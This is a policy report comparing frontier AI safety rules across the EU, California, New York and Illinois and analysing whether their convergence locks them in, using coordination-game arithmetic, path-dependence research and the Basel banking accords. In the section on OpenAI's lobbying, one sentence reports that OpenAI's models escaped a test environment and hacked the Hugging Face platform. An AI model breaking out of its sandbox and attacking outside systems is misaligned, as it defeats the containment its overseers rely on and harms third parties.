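# Shared frontier AI safety rules across jurisdictions: does convergence make them hard to leave?

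## The shared design of frontier AI safety rules and where it has been adopted

Frontier AI safety rules are the laws, codes and public commitments that apply to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted such rules, and several governments have brokered voluntary versions. The texts set out similar duties, which this report calls the shared design. A developer above a size threshold must write and publish a document on how it handles severe risks, assess its models for those risks, act to reduce them and, in most places, report serious incidents to an authority.

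*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine frontier AI safety texts and covers events up to June 2026. All nine contain duties to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risk and mitigate risk. Fewer than nine are in force, because the texts include a vetoed bill, two pending bills and a company's proposal. The overlap still raises the question of whether a government that later wants a different rule would find the change harder because others share the present one.

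### Safety frameworks began as company policy

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Most frameworks are chains of if-then commitments. The developer picks a few kinds of severe harm, works out which model capabilities would make each one possible, and tests for those capabilities as its models improve. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, a typical framework has two thresholds. A model that crosses the first, a capability threshold, could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards. The developer then applies safeguards and checks the remaining risk against the second threshold to decide whether it is low enough to deploy the model or train it further.

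The usual example is a model that could walk an amateur through making a biological weapon. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a primer from a research organisation then called ARC Evals, the developer of such a model needs controls so reliable that no user can extract that help, and security strong enough that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A developer without the controls should withhold the model, even from its own staff. A developer without the security should stop building models with such capabilities until its security is strong enough.

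Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the earliest of these policies on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's primer came out, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. The policy implied a pause in training whenever the company's models became too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would score each model from "low" to "critical" on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and deploy only models rated "medium" or below, according to Dawn's *OpenAI releases guidelines to gauge AI risks* (2023).

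The people behind these documents already had regulation in mind. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation. It hoped companies would work out the details in practice, so regulators could then use tested procedures and hire people who had run them. The British government adopted the idea as "responsible capability scaling". In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it hoped all frontier developers would adopt such policies.

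### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

That wish came closest to being fulfilled at the AI Seoul Summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

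The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a short document. In the preamble, each company promises to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Eight numbered clauses then list what the company will do and what the framework should cover.

- **Clause I** is about assessment. Companies will assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider results from outside evaluators and from their home governments, again as appropriate.
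- **Clause II** asks for thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The company sets them itself, with input from "trusted actors", and must explain how it chose them and give examples of intolerable situations. It must also monitor how close a model is to a breach.
- **Clause III** asks the company to say how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
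- **Clause IV** deals with a model that reaches a threshold. The company will continue development or deployment only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the line. In the extreme, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **Clause V** commits companies to keep investing in their ability to do all this, and to take account of emerging best practice and international standards.
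- **Clause VI** turns to internal accountability: assigned roles, governance structures and enough resources.
- **Clause VII** promises public transparency about implementation, with an exception where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments.
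- **Clause VIII** asks companies to explain how outsiders take part in the process, "if at all".

The text defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models and sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so each company has to judge for itself whether a model counts. It also doesn't require companies to report incidents to a government. By the time the design became law, it included numerical thresholds and a duty to report incidents.

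The commitments have no enforcement mechanism, and the record of compliance is mixed. OpenAI largely had its framework already. Its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) cited the version from December 2023 and promised a revision. Around the time of the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories without a published framework, including Mistral AI, Zhipu and Nvidia, and noted that IBM had only summarised its existing practices. Nvidia later published a framework, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

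Some published frameworks also omit things that the clauses describe. Nine of those twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, although clause IV covers both. An outside tracker that CSIS cites gave Anthropic a B– for its performance on the commitments and every other leading developer a C or worse.

Clause IV is the most demanding promise in the text, and it appears to have been applied at least once. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to vetted organisations. CSIS considers that decision consistent with the Seoul commitments but stresses that no authority could have compelled it. The American states have not reached a consensus on making this promise a legal duty. Their laws mostly adopted the paperwork from the Seoul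 commitments: the framework, the assessment and the publication.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire, a looser relative

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of large advanced economies produced a separate voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which recommends eleven actions to organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 later asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, to find a way to monitor who follows the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose on 7 February 2025.

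The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections:

1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risk
2. how it manages risk and secures its information
3. what it publishes about its systems
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents
5. whether it labels AI-generated content
6. what safety research it funds
7. what it does for wider human interests, such as digital literacy

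Nearly all the questions ask the organisation to describe what it does. One asks how it defines and classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Another is a yes-or-no question about whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. None requires the organisation to adopt a threshold or to hold back a dangerous model.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question and renew its report each year. OECD staff check only that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links open. They do not assess the substance of the answers, and public listing is not a certification, though the OECD can remove an organisation whose report proves inaccurate. Under these rules, a company could truthfully answer that it has no risk thresholds and stay on the list.

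The range of respondents also sets the scheme apart. The OECD's public list holds 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Respondents include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. The OECD (2026) deliberately widened the scheme with version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, which has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers and is aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms.

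The Hiroshima framework covers some of the same subjects as the shared design, such as risk assessment, mitigation and incidents, but lacks its core. It has no coverage threshold and does not require respondents to have a safety framework. Counting it as another adoption would overstate how far the design has spread. It is better evidence that large developers already report on similar matters to several bodies at once.

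### The European code and the three state laws

Binding rules came in 2025 and 2026. In the European Union, 13 independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk", who can follow it to show that they meet the binding duties of the EU's AI Act.

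California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first American state law specifically on frontier AI safety. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law requires all frontier developers to publish a report before deploying a new model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. It also requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework.

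Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The final version, which dropped several stricter provisions, imposes similar duties and uses California's test for who must comply.

Illinois approved SB 315 in the first half of 2026. The bill follows the same general pattern but also requires a third-party evaluation, which California and New York had both considered and dropped.

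| Regime | Date | Legal force | Who is covered | Duties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary | 20 signatory companies, for their frontier models | Published framework; risk assessment and mitigation; no development or deployment in the extreme case | UK government |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | February 2025; version 2.0 in May 2026 | Voluntary | Any developer, deployer or provider of advanced AI in an eligible jurisdiction | Yearly answers to a questionnaire; no duty to have a framework | OECD |
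| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | July 2025 | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act duties behind it are binding | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Published framework; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reporting; outside evaluation, with exceptions | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Statute; penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Frontier developers, with the framework duty only for large ones | Published framework; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reporting; whistleblower protection | Future of Privacy Forum |
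| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Statute | Large developers, on California's test | Published framework; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reporting | CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Statute | Frontier developers and their third-party evaluators | Published framework; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reporting; compulsory outside evaluation; whistleblower protection | CSIS |

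The duties in the last four rows are similar, but the coverage differs much more. The European rules cover more models than any of the state laws and more kinds of harm, including violations of fundamental rights. CSIS describes this as agreement on how to govern a model but disagreement on what to govern.

### Lock-in and the three kinds of departure

Convergence means that rules in different jurisdictions become alike, whether or not anyone planned it, while harmonization is deliberate alignment. The G7's Hiroshima Process was weak harmonization, since it aligned what companies report but did not change national laws. The similarity between EU and US state rules looks more like convergence. CSIS doubts that Europe exported its model and points instead to the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups that worked on most of these texts between late 2023 and 2025. For example, Yoshua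 Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, campaigned for a stricter California bill, SB 1047, and after its defeat chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the European code.

Lock-in is a stronger claim than either. A rule is locked in when a jurisdiction keeps it because leaving would bring losses, even though a better rule is available. For example, a country whose neighbours all use one railway track gauge may keep that gauge long after its engineers have come to prefer another, because its trains would otherwise have to stop at the border. Matching its neighbours gives the country a compatibility benefit, which it would lose by switching alone. For AI rules, one such benefit would be a developer's ability to satisfy several regulators with one safety framework.

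Persistence alone does not prove lock-in, since governments may keep a rule simply because they like it. Imitation does not prove it either. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" because the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards California's text once it was final. This is good evidence that legislators copied a benchmark, but it does not show whether New York would have been worse off if it had refused to.

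A jurisdiction can depart from the shared design in three ways. It can add a stricter requirement, as Illinois did by making outside evaluation compulsory. It can adopt a looser rule, such as letting developers keep their frameworks private. Or it can choose a different design, such as licensing, which requires developers to get official permission before releasing a model. OpenAI publicly argued for licensing in 2023.

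The cost of departing from the shared design probably depends on the change. A company that already writes a framework for California could meet a stricter Illinois rule by adding to it. If Illinois loosened its rule, the company might save very little, because it would still owe California the full document. Licensing would need an agency with the staff and authority to refuse a release, which published frameworks don't provide. A jurisdiction would need that agency even if no other jurisdiction had rules, so only part of the cost of licensing could come from the similarity between jurisdictions' rules.

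Any estimate of how hard shared rules are to leave also has to exclude the effects of politics. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry, a year before any American state had enacted the shared design. A strict bill can evidently fail even when there is no common standard to depart from. The question is how much harder it is for a government to add stricter rules, loosen existing ones or adopt a different design because other jurisdictions already have the same rules.

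## The case that convergence locks the design in

In the strongest version of the lock-in argument, governments could find a shared rule hard to leave even after all of them had come to prefer another. Developers and regulators gain when several jurisdictions use the same rule, and the gain grows with each new adopter. A government that moved to a better rule first would lose that gain, so each waits for the others. Meanwhile, companies, evaluators and agencies build their work around the existing rule, which makes changing it more expensive. Once every jurisdiction has the same rule, any flaw in it affects all of them, and evidence that a better rule exists becomes scarce because nobody can watch an alternative at work.

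Several authors have made parts of this argument, but none of them puts it all together for frontier AI. The economists Brian Arthur and Paul David developed the idea that adoption encourages further adoption, and the political scientist Paul Pierson applied it to politics. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner worked out when a group fails to move to a better standard. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued that shared bank rules spread the same mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that early policy choices can last a long time, and also favours aligned standards.

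### Six jurisdictions and one better rule

The waiting problem is a coordination game, a situation in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Suppose a jurisdiction's payoff is the merit of its rule, plus a compatibility benefit *b* for every other jurisdiction with the same rule, minus a switching cost if it changes:

payoff = merit + *b* × (number of other users) − switching cost

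The following numbers are hypothetical. Six jurisdictions share a rule worth 10. A better rule would be worth 13, but switching would subtract 1 from that value. We assume for now that the better rule has a different design, such as licensing, and is fully incompatible with the current one.

If *b* is 1, a jurisdiction that stays with its five partners gets 10 + 5 = 15. If it switches to the new rule alone, it gets 13 − 1 = 12. If all six switch together, each gets 13 + 5 − 1 = 17. All six would be better off under the new rule, but none has a reason to switch alone.

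If *b* is 0.3, staying is worth 11.5 and leaving without the others is still worth 12, so a single government can leave on its own. The two options are equal when 10 + 5*b* = 12, so the tipping point is *b* = 0.4.

| Compatibility benefit *b* | Everyone stays | One leaves alone for a different design | Everyone moves | One makes a compatible addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 | 17 | 17 |
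| 0.4 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 11.5 | 12 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The tipping point also depends on how many jurisdictions share the rule. A jurisdiction that leaves alone benefits only if the gain in merit, minus the switching cost, exceeds *b* times the number of partners it gives up. Here the net gain is 2, so leaving is worthwhile only if *b* is below 0.4 with five partners, or below 0.2 with ten. Each new adopter therefore makes the rule harder to leave, even if the rule and the benefit per partner stay the same. Convergence could lock in a design in this way, in addition to whatever keeps a law in place in a single jurisdiction.

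The last column of the table shows the payoffs when a government keeps the common framework duty and adds a stricter requirement worth 3, again at a cost of 1. Its rules still fit with its partners' rules, so at *b* = 1 it gets 17 without waiting for anybody. Illinois's mandatory outside evaluation is roughly this kind of addition. The lock-in argument therefore applies much more strongly to switching designs than to adding requirements. An addition could still reduce compatibility, for example by requiring a format that no other regulator accepts.

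Even a jurisdiction that left for licensing could keep some of the benefit, because its licensing authority could accept a developer's already published framework as part of the application. At *b* = 1, a lone leaver would then get 12 plus the share of the 5 it kept, and leaving would beat staying once that share passed 60 percent. Accepting the framework would act as a converter between the two sets of rules. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters as one way to make products compatible, alongside decentralised adoption, negotiation in a standards body and following a leader. A legal converter of this kind would be easier to set up than a treaty.

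This example can't be used to estimate the real value of *b*. For AI rules, the benefit is mostly less compliance work for developers, which is why Bommasani and colleagues want states to harmonise. That benefit reaches a government only indirectly, through lobbying, investment or the availability of products, and the government may give it little weight.

### Why adoption might feed on itself

A rule has increasing returns if each new user makes it more valuable to the next. Arthur's standard illustration, from 1989, is a choice between two technologies, and Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reproduce his numbers in *Path Dependence*. Technology A has a payoff of 10 for its first adopter, rising by 1 for every ten earlier adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. Their payoffs would be equal if each had 30 adoptions, and at 100 adoptions each, B's would be 34 and A's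 20. But the first adopter chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. That makes A slightly better for the next adopter, who also chooses it. Later adopters do the same, so B never reaches 30 adoptions.

Published frameworks could be like A. Companies were already writing them, so a law that required them had some benefit immediately. Licensing could be more like B, worth little to the first government that has to staff an agency but much more once several agencies share test results. It is a guess that licensing would improve this way, but the example shows how an approach could lose early for reasons that have little to do with its eventual worth.

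Economists call such a process path dependent because its outcome depends on the order of events as well as on the merits of the options. David made the idea famous in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard. In his account, typists learned QWERTY because the machines used it, and manufacturers built QWERTY machines because typists knew it. An entry on the economic history site EH.net, also titled *Path Dependence*, lists the conditions David thought necessary. The parts of the system have to work together technically, a common technique has to bring growing returns, and investments in it have to be hard to reverse.

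Frontier AI rules meet these conditions only partly. Using one framework for several regulators does bring a return to scale. But the technical link is much weaker than that between railways, because a developer can send different documents to Sacramento and Brussels with some extra work. The investments are mostly in staff, templates and procedures, which a company can change more easily than a railway can re-lay track.

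Still, procedures can be more durable than they look. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended his account from machines to institutions. He argued that past experience gives people matching expectations and lets them coordinate without anyone in charge. Organisations also need information channels and codes, which resemble long-lived capital equipment. For example, an incident report form is useful because the developer knows how to fill it in and the agency knows how to read it. A new form makes some of that knowledge useless.

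Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that such processes are likely to be common in political life. A blog post, the Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008), quotes the four features of politics on which he based this:

- Politics depends on collective action, so one group's effort may achieve little until others join in.
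- Institutions are dense, and a change to one rule can disturb many others.
- People who hold political authority can use it to increase their advantage.
- Politics is complex and opaque, which makes it hard to tell whether a policy has failed.

All four forces could help preserve a frontier AI law. For instance, an evaluator whose business depends on compulsory evaluations will defend them, and voters can't easily judge whether a safety framework prevented anything. But these forces operate within a single jurisdiction and would protect California's law even if no other state had one, so they give no reason to think that similarity between laws makes them harder to leave. Policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to another, doesn't give a reason either.

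### When a group fails to switch

It seems odd that the six jurisdictions in the example would stay where they are if all of them would prefer 17 to 15. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that the benefits of a standard cannot trap an industry in an inferior one when a better one is available, provided the firms have complete information and identical preferences.

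The six jurisdictions illustrate why. Suppose *b* is 1 and the governments decide one after another, each knowing everyone's payoffs. Once two have moved, a third gets 14 by joining them and 13 by staying with the three that remain, so it joins. The fourth, fifth and sixth gain even more by joining. The second government can foresee this, and so can the first, which accepts a temporary loss because it knows everyone will end up with 17.

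With incomplete information, the group can stay with the old standard even though switching would have been better, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia." Suppose the first government doesn't know how the others value the new rule, and thinks that either all five will follow or none will. If the probability that they follow is *p*, switching has an expected payoff of 12 + 5*p*, which exceeds 15 only if *p* is above 0.6. A government that puts the probability at one half will stay, and if the other five are equally unsure, they will stay too, even though all six want the change.

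The obvious remedy is for governments to talk to each other, and Farrell and Saloner also discuss how far communication can overcome the problem. In the example, an honest exchange would be enough, since all six want the same thing and no one gains by misleading the rest. It is harder if some of them prefer the old rule, because those governments have reason to exaggerate their reluctance and the others have reason to doubt them. AI regulators have many places to talk, including summits and the OECD, but a minister's promise at a summit does not bind the legislature that would have to pass the law.

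Timing adds a separate difficulty. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner found that when a transition has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the losses from temporary incompatibility. In the example, the first mover drops from 15 to 12 and returns to 15 only when three others have joined it, whereas the last mover goes straight to 17. Three American states took about nine months to approve similar frontier AI laws, and they had no common rule to give up. A government that moved first to licensing might have to wait longer than that for others to join, through an election or two, while companies complained.

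The same paper describes the opposite mistake, "excess momentum", in which a group moves too readily and strands the users of the old standard. Suppose five jurisdictions have switched to a rule that the sixth considers worse than its own, worth 8 to it instead of 10. The sixth gets 10 if it keeps its own rule and 8 + 5 − 1 = 12 if it follows the others, so it follows. Compatibility can therefore also pull a government away from a rule it prefers, if enough of its partners leave.

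### Harmful lock-in is hard to find

The best-known critics of the lock-in argument are Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who spent years checking its famous cases. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they do not deny that history matters, but they complain that other economists use "path dependence" for three very different things. An early choice may last and do no harm. A choice may turn out badly although nobody could have known better when they made it. Or people may pick, or keep, an inferior option even though a better one is known and within reach. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third case as a failure, because the error was avoidable, and they think such errors are very difficult to establish.

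Their standard is also demanding for the six jurisdictions. At *b* = 1, each government loses 2 by staying, or 12 for the whole group. If the group would lose more than 12 in negotiating a joint move, it is right to stay, and nothing has failed. Anyone who claims that AI rules are locked in therefore has to name a better rule and estimate how much the group would lose in getting everyone to adopt it.

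Liebowitz and Margolis also object that the people in Arthur's table are too passive. If someone owned technology B, they could offer the first adopters a discount and recover the money later. If nobody owned it, the users could agree among themselves to adopt it. And users who expect a hundred others to follow will choose B from the beginning. The example also requires the technology that starts out worse to improve faster, which Liebowitz and Margolis see no general reason to expect. This last objection is mainly about how a group first chooses a bad standard. In the game with six jurisdictions, both rules have the same *b*, and the governments can still get stuck simply because the old rule already has users.

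The two economists found little support for the famous cases of lock-in. Most of the claims for the Dvorak keyboard, QWERTY's supposedly superior rival, went back to August Dvorak's own writings. He had also supervised the navy study that supporters liked to cite, and other studies found little or no advantage. In home video, VHS beat Beta because its larger cassette could record for longer. Beta had come out two years earlier, so buyers abandoned an established format for one they preferred. This contradicts the usual story that Beta was the better format and lost because VHS had got ahead.

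The closest evidence comes from work by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein, reported by Liebowitz and Margolis, on how American states adopted statutes for limited liability companies. The states tended towards uniform laws, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. In related work, Kobayashi and Ribstein found uniformity mostly in areas of law where it was particularly useful. This counts against the idea that states get stuck with whatever came first. But if states converge where uniformity is valuable, they would also lose the most by abandoning the shared rules in those areas.

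There is a good reply to the critics, whose case rests on the profit motive. An entrepreneur who can move everyone from a worse product to a better one keeps part of the gain. But nobody owns licensing, and nobody can pay Illinois to try it first in the hope of charging New York later. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves accept that politicians are imperfect substitutes for entrepreneurs, and they are "less sanguine" about escaping path dependence where law evolves out of earlier law. They also admit that less is known about path dependence outside markets.

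On the other hand, six jurisdictions that read each other's bills can coordinate far more easily than millions of typists. The critics' work doesn't prove that AI rules are easy to leave, but it does mean we can't presume that rules are stuck because they are widely shared. Anyone who claims this has to prove it. International drug testing rules, which have a much longer history than any AI law, are one place to look for evidence.

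### Early choices that last

One of the California report's eight principles is that early decisions about technology and governance can create "enduring path dependencies". Governor Newsom asked for the report in the month he vetoed SB 1047, and it came out in June 2025, about three months before he signed SB 53.

Its main example is the internet. The early protocols served a small community of users who trusted each other, and their designers gave little thought to what would happen when strangers joined. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them in a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris but left the weaknesses in place. As the network passed from the military to commerce, it took on many more kinds of users and owners. By then, according to the report, the security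 flaws were effectively locked in.

Bommasani and colleagues use this history to argue that, because policy windows close, governments should assess risks and build in safety while a technology is young. They also want early frameworks to be flexible, and recommend that lawmakers provide ways to update the thresholds that decide who is covered, or to replace the measure. These provisions are sensible protection against one kind of lock-in, but they do little about the kind in the coordination game, where a government could change its rule but holds back because the others have not changed theirs.

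The same report encourages California to align its standards with those of other jurisdictions so that developers don't face a patchwork. It also insists that states keep their duty to protect their citizens and fit policies to their own needs. Its recommendations to choose early, because early choices last, and to choose something similar to what other jurisdictions have together contain most of the conditions for lock-in. The report doesn't conclude that lock-in would result, and this doesn't strictly follow, since a government could align the format of its documents and remain free on everything else.

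The internet case is rather weak evidence about laws. A protocol is built into every machine on the network, and all of them have to change to keep communicating, whereas a legislature can amend a statute with a single vote. The report's tobacco example is a closer comparison. The first American regulation of the industry, in 1966, required one mild line of warning on cigarette packs. The companies had lobbied for it over stronger versions, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack, and the weak federal rule then overrode what states wanted to do. That early legal choice lasted and did real damage, but lobbying and federal law explain why it lasted, without any benefit from compatibility.

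### One mistake in every country

A shared rule also carries a risk even if no one ever wants to leave it, because any mistake in the rule applies everywhere at once. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, makes this argument using the Basel Accords, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses.

The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, set the first standards in 1988. Banks had to hold capital worth 8 percent of their risk-adjusted assets. A bank that lent $1,000 to a business needed $80 of capital. For a $1,000 home loan it needed $40, because the rules gave mortgages half the weight. Later, it needed only $16 for $1,000 of highly rated securities backed by mortgages. The $40 required for a $1,000 mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of these securities.

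Banks responded by holding more of these securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds did, and by concentrating more heavily on them. When American borrowers with poor credit began to default, investors could not tell which banks were exposed and stopped lending to banks. Romano thinks the damage might have been largely confined to American banks if the rules had not encouraged banks all over the world to buy the same securities. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) raised a related worry that the revised accord, Basel III, ignored how similar financial institutions had become.

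The low weight for mortgages was reasonable when the Committee chose it, because banks in the 1980s gave home loans to people with good credit, and these loans were safer than loans to small firms. Twenty years later the same category contained loans to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising, but the weights had not changed. Romano suggests that years of good results had made regulators complacent, and that they knew how hard it would be to get many nations to agree on a revision. Even after the crisis, the revised accords raised capital requirements but kept the preference for home loans.

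This is the closest Romano's account comes to lock-in, but she qualifies it. American regulators could have demanded more capital on their own. They had always added a separate leverage ratio, a simple limit on borrowing, to the international rules. This is the sort of compatible addition that is worthwhile in the coordination game. They did not raise the requirement for risky mortgages, partly because politicians of all persuasions wanted more people to own homes. Banks might also have copied one another to some extent without Basel. Romano does not say that every harmonised rule is dangerous. A plain leverage ratio, for example, would not have pushed banks towards any particular asset.

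That last qualification matters for AI because the shared design leaves a good deal open. Each developer writes its own framework and picks its own safeguards, so developers could comply in very different ways. The risk is that the rules all omit the same things. If every law lists the same few catastrophic harms, developers have little legal reason to test for others, and the incident reporting duties may already share a gap. A common compute threshold is more like a Basel risk weight, because a company can see exactly where the line is and plan its models around it.

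Large countries can also leave a harmonised regime. GlobalCapital's *Financial regulation at risk of fragmenting as US deviates from Basel* quotes Michael Hsu, the acting head of one American banking agency, on the growing risk of competition between regulators after the United States retreated from a plan to strengthen bank capital rules. The Basel history supports the claim that shared rules are slow to improve much more strongly than the claim that a determined government cannot leave them.

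Romano's own remedy, proposed in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), was to give countries a legitimate way to depart from the shared rules. A country that wanted a different rule would submit it to the other members for review. If they approved it, they would monitor its effects and could withdraw permission if it increased the danger to the world's banks. Other countries could see how the rule worked before deciding whether to adopt it. This would inform governments that are waiting because they don't know whether a new rule is any good or whether anyone else would want it.

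## The case that a common design is useful and can be strengthened

The companies and officials who promoted the state laws think that governments can share a rule and still improve it. They want every jurisdiction to start from the same duties and add to them as models become more dangerous. In the coordination game, this is the compatible addition, which lets a government improve its rule without losing its partners. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) is the most detailed plan for doing this across the United States.

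### States first, then Congress

OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism". States pass frontier AI laws that resemble one another, and Congress then adopts what the laws have in common. OpenAI thinks California, New York and Illinois have already shown enough agreement for Congress to start. It wants a federal law to contain at least:

- evaluation and mitigation of severe risks
- published safety frameworks and transparency reports
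- a yearly audit by an independent third party
- reports of critical safety incidents
- security for unreleased model weights
- protection for whistleblowers
- enforceable penalties

This list already goes further than what the three states have in common, because only Illinois requires outside audits. OpenAI describes the state laws as a foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint". The main addition would be a larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Once all this was in place, federal law would preempt, or displace, state laws on the same risks.

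In July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave a shorter list of essentials in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026): a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He argues that if enough states pass laws that mirror one another on these points, the country will have a national standard in practice before Congress votes on one.

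OpenAI addressed the worry about lock-in in a LinkedIn post about SB 53 on 21 August 2026, quoted by Willing (2026) in *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*: "Harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place." OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, so its support for a stricter version is a change of position.

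Governor Newsom had similar hopes for SB 53 when he signed it. In his *SB 53 Signing Message* to legislators, posted by California Compute, he wrote of a chance to "provide a blueprint" for AI policy beyond the state's borders. The law also has a modest mechanism for revision. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year, taking account of new technology and international standards, according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

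Joseph Dunne, a research professor at George Washington University, describes the three state laws as layers of one coherent compliance regime in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). California supplies transparency, New York combines incident reporting with an oversight office, and Illinois adds the audit. He expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's data protection law. If he is right, Illinois alone could raise the standard nationwide. The laws are less coherent than he suggests, though, since New York gives a developer 72 hours to report most incidents and the other two states usually allow 15 days.

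### What matching rules save

The most common argument for harmonization is that it saves companies money. OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom about a "patchwork of state rules" in a letter a year before its blueprint. Lehane now adds that a patchwork would be hard to enforce and would divert developers' resources from safety. The California report made the same case for aligned standards.

Suppose a developer spends 100 on a safety framework for its first state and another 10 to file it in each further state with the same rule. Complying in three states would cost 120, instead of 300 if each state required a different framework. If all three states then add an audit that costs 50, the total rises to 170 if they accept the same audit report, or 270 if each requires its own audit. Stricter rules can therefore keep most of the saving as long as regulators accept the same documents. OpenAI's blueprint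 asks for common audit standards so that one audit can be used in several jurisdictions.

Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor Lehane's article estimates how much a developer would spend complying with three different state laws, or how much it would save if the laws matched. Dunne and CSIS don't estimate this either. The compatibility benefit *b* in the coordination game is therefore still a guess.

The closest evidence on cost is OpenAI's statement, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reports without a figure, that its tighter security for training and evaluation took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a company would have to pay for that work under a single national rule too. Harmonization only removes the cost of doing the same job several times in different ways. For a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, a few extra documents may be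 a small expense compared with the safeguards themselves.

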